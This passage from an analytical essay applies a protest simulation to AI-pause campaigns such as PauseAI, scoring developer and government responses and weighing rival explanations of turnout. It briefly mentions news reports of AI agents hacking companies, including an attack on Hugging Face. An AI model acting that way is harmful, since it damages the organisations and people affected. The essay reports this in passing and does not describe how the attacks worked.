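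Comparing companies would not separate the influence of protests from that of accidents either. OpenAI has faced blockades and has paused twice, but it also had the most notorious accident. A researcher would need a company with many protests and no accidents, or internal records of why managers acted. The California case may make some of OpenAI's records public if it gets far enough.

### Ten responses under three rules

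DIMESim does not require that protest cause a response, only that supporters read the response as success or failure. Whether observers can score it is therefore a separate matter from who deserves the credit. The table below applies three rules to five responses by developers and five by governments:

- Halt: all frontier developers stop training more capable models, at least for a time.
- Binding act: a government or court legally compels a frontier developer to do something.
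- Acknowledgement: a developer or government publicly accepts that frontier development should stop, slow down or stay within limits.

| Response | Halt | Binding act | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep training after the open letter, 2023 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August 2026 | Failure | Failure | Success |
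| Amodei calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, September 2026 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| The FTC sends subpoenas, October 2026 | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Developers release new frontier models, November 2026 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Trump and Xi discuss guardrails, November 2026 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
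| California sues OpenAI, November 2026 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits, November 2026 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Share of failures | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The failure rate changes by 30 points but stays above about 55 per cent, the level at which latent radicals take over in the simulation when failure is hard to contest. The only demand that succeeds under the second rule is one for documents, which would not delay a model.

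A small change to the third rule moves the result much further. If supporters are content when someone in authority acknowledges the danger, even without accepting a slowdown, then the Bletchley Declaration, the accord, the Shenzhen talks and California's suit all become successes, and failures fall from 70 to 30 per cent. When F, the setting that makes failure hard to contest, is 0.6, a fully committed supporter without persuasive friends perceives failure in 42 per cent of steps under the stricter reading and 18 per cent under the looser one. By the hand calculation, conventional supporters start to drift towards radical tactics at about 25 per cent. The same ten events therefore lead to a forecast of drift if supporters wanted a slowdown, and of no drift if they only wanted the danger acknowledged.

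### Which events to count

The choice of ten events also affects the result, and nobody has an obvious list to start from. Using the rule of acknowledgement of the demand throughout, different choices give these rates of failure:

| Events counted | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ten in the table | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Developers' responses only | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Governments' responses only | 5 of 5 | 100% |
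| The ten, plus OpenAI's second pause and Pachocki's proposal | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| The ten, with the three companies' November releases as separate events | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Every month from April 2023 to November 2026 | 41 of 44 | 93% |

Developers look far more responsive than governments under this rule, because it counts statements and developers' leaders have written many. Governments look more responsive under the binding-act rule, because a company cannot issue an official act.

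The monthly count treats each month as one step and records a success only if the month contained one of the acknowledgements in the table. Only August, September and November 2026 count as successes. This method is probably the closest to how DIMESim works, because the simulated authority cannot stay silent. But a supporter who joined in September 2026 did not experience the forty earlier failures, and by the end of November had seen one failure in three months. PauseAI's veterans and its many new members may therefore have very different impressions of how the campaign is going.

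News coverage also biases any list of concessions. Reporters write about a pause or a lawsuit but rarely report that a company ignored a letter, so a researcher who collects responses from the news will overestimate how often movements succeed. Starting from a list of demands would avoid this, because the researcher would record an outcome for each demand, including no reply.

### Answers that are neither yes nor no

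Several responses do not fit either signal. OpenAI's November proposal resembles the pledge that Michaël Trazzi fasted for in 2025, a promise to stop if competitors also stopped. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and invite every developer to say the same. But the proposal sets no threshold for stopping and names no one to check compliance, so nobody could show that a company had broken its promise.

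California's suit is still awaiting a judgment. The table scores it as a failure under the binding-act rule because filing a suit compels only a legal defence. A court order would change that score to a success. Entering the state's chance of winning, say 0.4, in the meantime would not capture how supporters respond. Some will celebrate the filing, others will wait for a judgment, and by then many may have left the movement. DIMESim has no delay between a protest and its outcome, so it cannot represent a movement that is waiting for a ruling.

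The phrase "joint guardrails" is even harder to interpret, because nobody outside the talks knows what the two presidents agreed, if anything. It could be a first step toward the treaty that PauseAI wants, or a diplomatic courtesy with no commitment behind it. Later events may show which, and supporters would then have to revise their view of what happened in November, whereas the simulated agents never reassess an earlier signal.

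A modeller who has to choose would do better to count unclear answers as failures than as successes. Simulated supporters can contest a failure but not a success, so this keeps their disagreement in the model. But it also raises p, the rate of failure signals, and makes F represent how generously supporters interpret unclear answers, which nobody has measured.

Premise 6 therefore holds only for supporters who will accept nothing short of a general halt, since they can agree that every response so far has been a failure. For everyone else, an observer has to guess what counts as success. Researchers could find out by asking marchers to mark each of the same ten events as a success or a failure. If most of them agreed, their answers would supply a value for p. If they disagreed, an average of 50 per cent might describe none of them, since half could see nearly every response as a success and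 the other half nearly every one as a failure.

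## What the distinction forecasts, set against rival explanations

If Mills's figure is right, PauseAI's march on 21 November drew around 1,000 people. DIMESim has the same number of supporters, so we can turn its percentages into a forecast by treating the marchers as its agents. This assumes that all of them protest lawfully at the start and that nobody joins later.

### How many would still be marching

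Thomas and colleagues give exact shares only for their two extreme scenarios. The middle rows below are estimates from their maps and from the hand calculation. In that calculation, a committed supporter without persuasive friends perceives failure in p times F of all steps, which is 16 per cent in both middle rows. The average supporter should therefore react in much the same way in both.

| Authority and failure | Perceived failure | Still active, of 1,000 | Inactive |
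|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive, easy to contest (p and F at 0.2) | 4% | About 450, of whom 310 alternate between lawful and radical tactics | 480 who would march again, and a few others |
| Responsive, hard to contest (p 0.2, F 0.8) | 16% | Probably half or more, with mixed tactics | Few latent radicals |
| Unresponsive, easy to contest (p 0.8, F 0.2) | 16% | Probably half or more, with mixed tactics | Few latent radicals |
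| Unresponsive, hard to contest (p and F at 0.8) | 64% | 140 to 210, nearly all lawful | About 790 latent radicals |

Attendance would thus be highest in a campaign that sometimes loses. In their supplementary material, Thomas and colleagues rate the number of active conventional protesters as low at both ends of the range of success and moderate in the middle. The coefficients suggest this is because perceived failure energises lawful protesters, while a long run of successes leaves them with no energy.

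The forecast about tactics is harder to believe. In the simulation, radical action is more common in the friendliest case than in the harshest, so concessions should bring more blockades. But according to the DIME model, people who succeed with lawful tactics keep using them. The simulated innovators switch tactics because their moral conviction and energy have fallen so low that even a slight willingness to change exceeds the average of the two. That looks more like a side effect of the decision rule than a fact about campaigners, and I would not expect PauseAI's members to start blockades after winning concessions from a government.

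The row that describes the pause campaigns depends on how supporters score the responses they get from developers and governments. The four failure rates below come from scoring the same ten responses in different ways. Conventional supporters start to drift towards radical tactics when they perceive failure in about a quarter of steps, so we can work out how many refusals a committed supporter must count as successes to avoid the drift.

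| What the supporter wants | Rate of failure | Refusals to reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| A halt by all developers | 100% | 75% |
| A legally binding act | 90% | 72% |
| An admission that development should slow or stay within limits | 70% | 64% |
| An admission that AI is dangerous | 30% | 17% |

Supporters who want a halt would have to see three out of every four refusals as successes, for as long as the refusals continue. Few people could do that, so the bottom row of the forecast is the most likely outcome for those who hold to the demand PauseAI marched for. Supporters who mainly want officials to take the danger seriously hardly need to reinterpret anything, and in the simulation latent radicals do not take over at a failure rate of 30 per cent. The November crowd probably included both kinds of supporter.

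The forecast also has no date, because the simulation does not define how long a step lasts. In the harshest case, most of the November marchers would have stopped marching by February 2027 if a step is a day, but would still be marching in 2032 if it is a month. A forecaster could make the simulation fit almost any turnout figure by choosing the step length afterwards.

### Dramatic events

DIMESim does not include newcomers, so it cannot explain the biggest change in these campaigns so far, the tens of thousands of people who signed up with PauseAI in September 2026. The simplest explanation for this surge is that dramatic events bring people in.

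On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build superintelligence. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the number of views at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Foot mentions a second cause, the news stories about AI agents hacking companies. But the attack on Hugging Face happened in July and the surge came in September, so the attack was probably not enough by itself, though it may have made Coxon's warning easier to believe.

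The surge did not begin with a concession. By 12 September, Coxon's announcement had passed 100 million views and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down the same day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that company leaders' calls for a slowdown "further fueled" public attention, so the essay probably helped recruit people once the surge was under way. Whether the essay was a concession is open to dispute. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but, as paddo points out, he then published a plan to keep building.

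If events are the main influence, participation should jump after accidents and warnings and sink in between, whatever the authorities concede. Sign-ups have followed this pattern so far, but protests less closely. Nine days after Coxon's announcement, Torrez found only about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. Turnout in the city later grew. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. A stock market debut is in some sense a dramatic event, but organisers can plan for it in advance.

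Events also do not fully explain the protests before September. PauseAI's London protests had grown from two people to about 300 by February, without any single event on the scale of Coxon's resignation.

### Money and organisers

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald (1977) argued in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* that there is usually enough discontent to support a movement, but that the money, time and organisations needed to make use of it vary. If they are right, turnout at AI protests should follow budgets and staff more closely than news or concessions.

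The October walkout is good evidence for this view. Irreplaceable launched before Coxon resigned, and its founders had already worked in climate, civil rights and union campaigns. The walkout page lists 18 partners, and Irreplaceable held a nationwide protest about two months after its launch. First-time volunteers could hardly have organized that so quickly, however frightened they were.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, gives similar evidence in his replies to readers of *One year of PauseAI UK*. When one reader asked why a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small, Miller answered that he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and that attendance always correlates strongly with the work spent organising. Some of the causation may run the other way, since organisers presumably work harder on a protest they expect to be large. He also said that about 20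 volunteers gave the branch more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked. If all 100 were at the February march, they made up a third of it.

Miller estimated a 20 per cent chance of having 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world, given the branch's staff at the time, and about 50 per cent if it had ten staff. He was raising money when he wrote this, so he had an incentive to think money matters.

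The September surge is the main evidence against the resource explanation, because sign-ups rose within days, faster than any budget grows. Organisers can turn interest into attendance, but they did not create the interest behind this surge.

Organisations can also lose people through their own quarrels. PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US after a dispute over attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claims that a major funder had refused to pay for any advocacy and that this further strained the international group. DIMESim cannot represent a supporter who leaves because of such a quarrel, since she is reacting to neither a success nor a failure.

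### Allies

A coalition with several causes should outlast a campaign with one, but that does not necessarily help the campaign for a pause. Suppose a coalition contains four causes, and each has a 60 per cent chance of lasting another year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 97 per cent, but the chance that the pause campaign survives is still 60 per cent. Allies improve its odds only if they help it directly, for example by lending it organisers or joining its marches.

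They seem to have done the latter in February. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the London march a success in uniting people worried about present harms with people worried about future AI, two long-opposed camps, and says they came in equal numbers. That would mean each camp brought 150 of the 300 marchers. Miller thinks PauseAI's share was larger, because many people came for both groups, but the alliance could still have nearly doubled the crowd.

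Broadening a coalition may weaken its demand. In December Pull the Plug asked its marchers to support oversight and regulation instead of a pause. But most of Irreplaceable's 18 partners work mainly on other issues, and they still endorsed a freeze. A strong demand may be easier to keep when a coalition forms around it than when two existing groups have to agree on a text. With so few cases this is a guess, and no coalition here is old enough to show whether breadth makes protest last.

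### Opponents

Thomas and colleagues say that a movement organised against the protesters would probably change their results. The pause campaigns have well-funded opponents, including Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 and has received over $140 million from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is more than 230 times what PauseAI has had since 2023. By late October 2026 it had spent about $35 million on that year's congressional elections, including $8.16 million against one Democratic candidate, Alex Bores.

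This money makes it riskier for politicians to side with the marchers but no harder for people to join a march, so its most likely effect is to make concessions rarer. In the simulation's terms, opponents would raise p. They could also help the campaigns by giving them a visible enemy. PauseAI's protests kept growing for more than a year after the super PAC appeared, though nobody knows how large they would have been without its spending.

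Opponents can also distort the evidence. In June 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, linked a set of fake social media accounts to Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC. One posed as a critic of AI and posted memes that promoted violence to stop it. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. A researcher looking for latent radicals on social media might have counted the fake critic as one.

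### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations can all be partly true. For example, people may join because of events and then stay because of organisers. But the explanations lead to different expectations in some situations, three of which could easily arise in 2027.

| Main influence | A half-year without incidents or concessions | A partial concession | A major release without an incident |
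|---|---|---|---|
| Responses and re-framing | People who leave turn to radical tactics first | More people stay, if they see it as a success | No immediate drop; a decline after many releases |
| Dramatic events | Turnout falls quickly | Little change | Turnout falls as fear fades |
| Money and organisers | Turnout holds if staff stay | Turnout falls if organisers move into official work | Little change |
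| Broad coalitions | Turnout holds, but fewer people ask for a pause | Allies who got what they wanted leave | Protests over other issues continue |
| Opponents | Turnout falls where they spend most | They campaign to reverse it | They use it to dismiss the warnings |

Releases will probably provide the earliest test because they are so frequent. PauseAI held a rally, which it described as its largest yet, twelve days after Anthropic's November release and three days after Google's. Fear had evidently not faded by then, but twelve days is too short a time to conclude much, especially so soon after the September surge.

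Six months without dramatic events would provide a better test. If PauseAI's protests keep doubling in size every seven months, a march of 1,000 in November implies one of about 2,000 by late June 2027. A turnout of 400 after such a quiet period would support the events explanation. A turnout of 2,000, mainly in cities where groups have hired organisers, would support McCarthy and Zald's explanation. Neither figure would test DIMESim, which concerns only how many of the original 1,000 return.

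A survey of marchers who did not return could test the simulation's account of how people leave, however long a step in the simulation is. In the harsh scenario, supporters take up radical tactics before they drop out. If most of the missing marchers said they had never considered a blockade and had become busy or lost interest, that account would be wrong.

Money, news and concessions tend to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Donors give more after an accident, and organisers plan marches around the news. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing twenty of forty local groups at random and paying for an organiser in each. If the chosen groups then kept more of their members than the others did, the organisers would be the most plausible reason.

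### Why protest is hard to forecast

Even a forecaster with the right explanation could miss the next surge. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) explained why major revolutions have taken nearly everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can persuade a few of them to speak up, which encourages others, and a government that seemed secure may lose its support very quickly. The revolution looks inevitable afterwards because so many people say they had wanted it all along, but nobody could have measured beforehand how many were hiding their views.

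The September surge has some of these features. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A week later, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times, 2026) referred to "long-simmering worries", which makes the surge sound as if it had been waiting to happen. But Kuran's theory is about people who conceal what they think, and prominent AI researchers had voiced these fears openly for years. Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Ilya Sutskever had all done so without setting off anything comparable. The theory fits better if the people hiding their views were members of the public who thought they were alone in worrying.

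Small differences between crowds can matter as much as hidden opinions. Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100 people in which a riot spreads through a chain reaction like the one that could lead developers to pause. The first person riots unconditionally, the second joins once one person is rioting, the third joins once two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, only the first person riots, even though interviews with everyone would have found the two crowds almost identical.

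Michael Macy and Anna Evtushenko (2020) returned to this puzzle in *Threshold models of collective behavior II* and considered people who sometimes act without waiting for others. A calculation that is not from their paper illustrates why that matters. Suppose each of the 99 people waiting in the second crowd has a one per cent chance per day of acting anyway. Any one of them would set off the rest, so the chance of a riot starting is 63 per cent on any given day and 98 per cent within four days. A forecaster who knew all this could be nearly sure that a riot was coming, but could not name the day. Real forecasters do not know anyone's threshold, and they rarely know who is watching whom.

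Forecasts about PauseAI UK's hopes for a march of a million people can differ widely. Before the September surge, one reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* gave a 50 per cent chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10 per cent chance that a serious but survivable accident would happen in time, and a 10 per cent chance that the government would respond by opening negotiations. Multiplied together, these give 0.5 per cent. Miller replied that the government would be much more likely to act after such an accident, and he put the chance of the accident at 30 per cent. If the chance of negotiations were then 50 per cent, the result would be 7.5 per cent, fifteen times higher.
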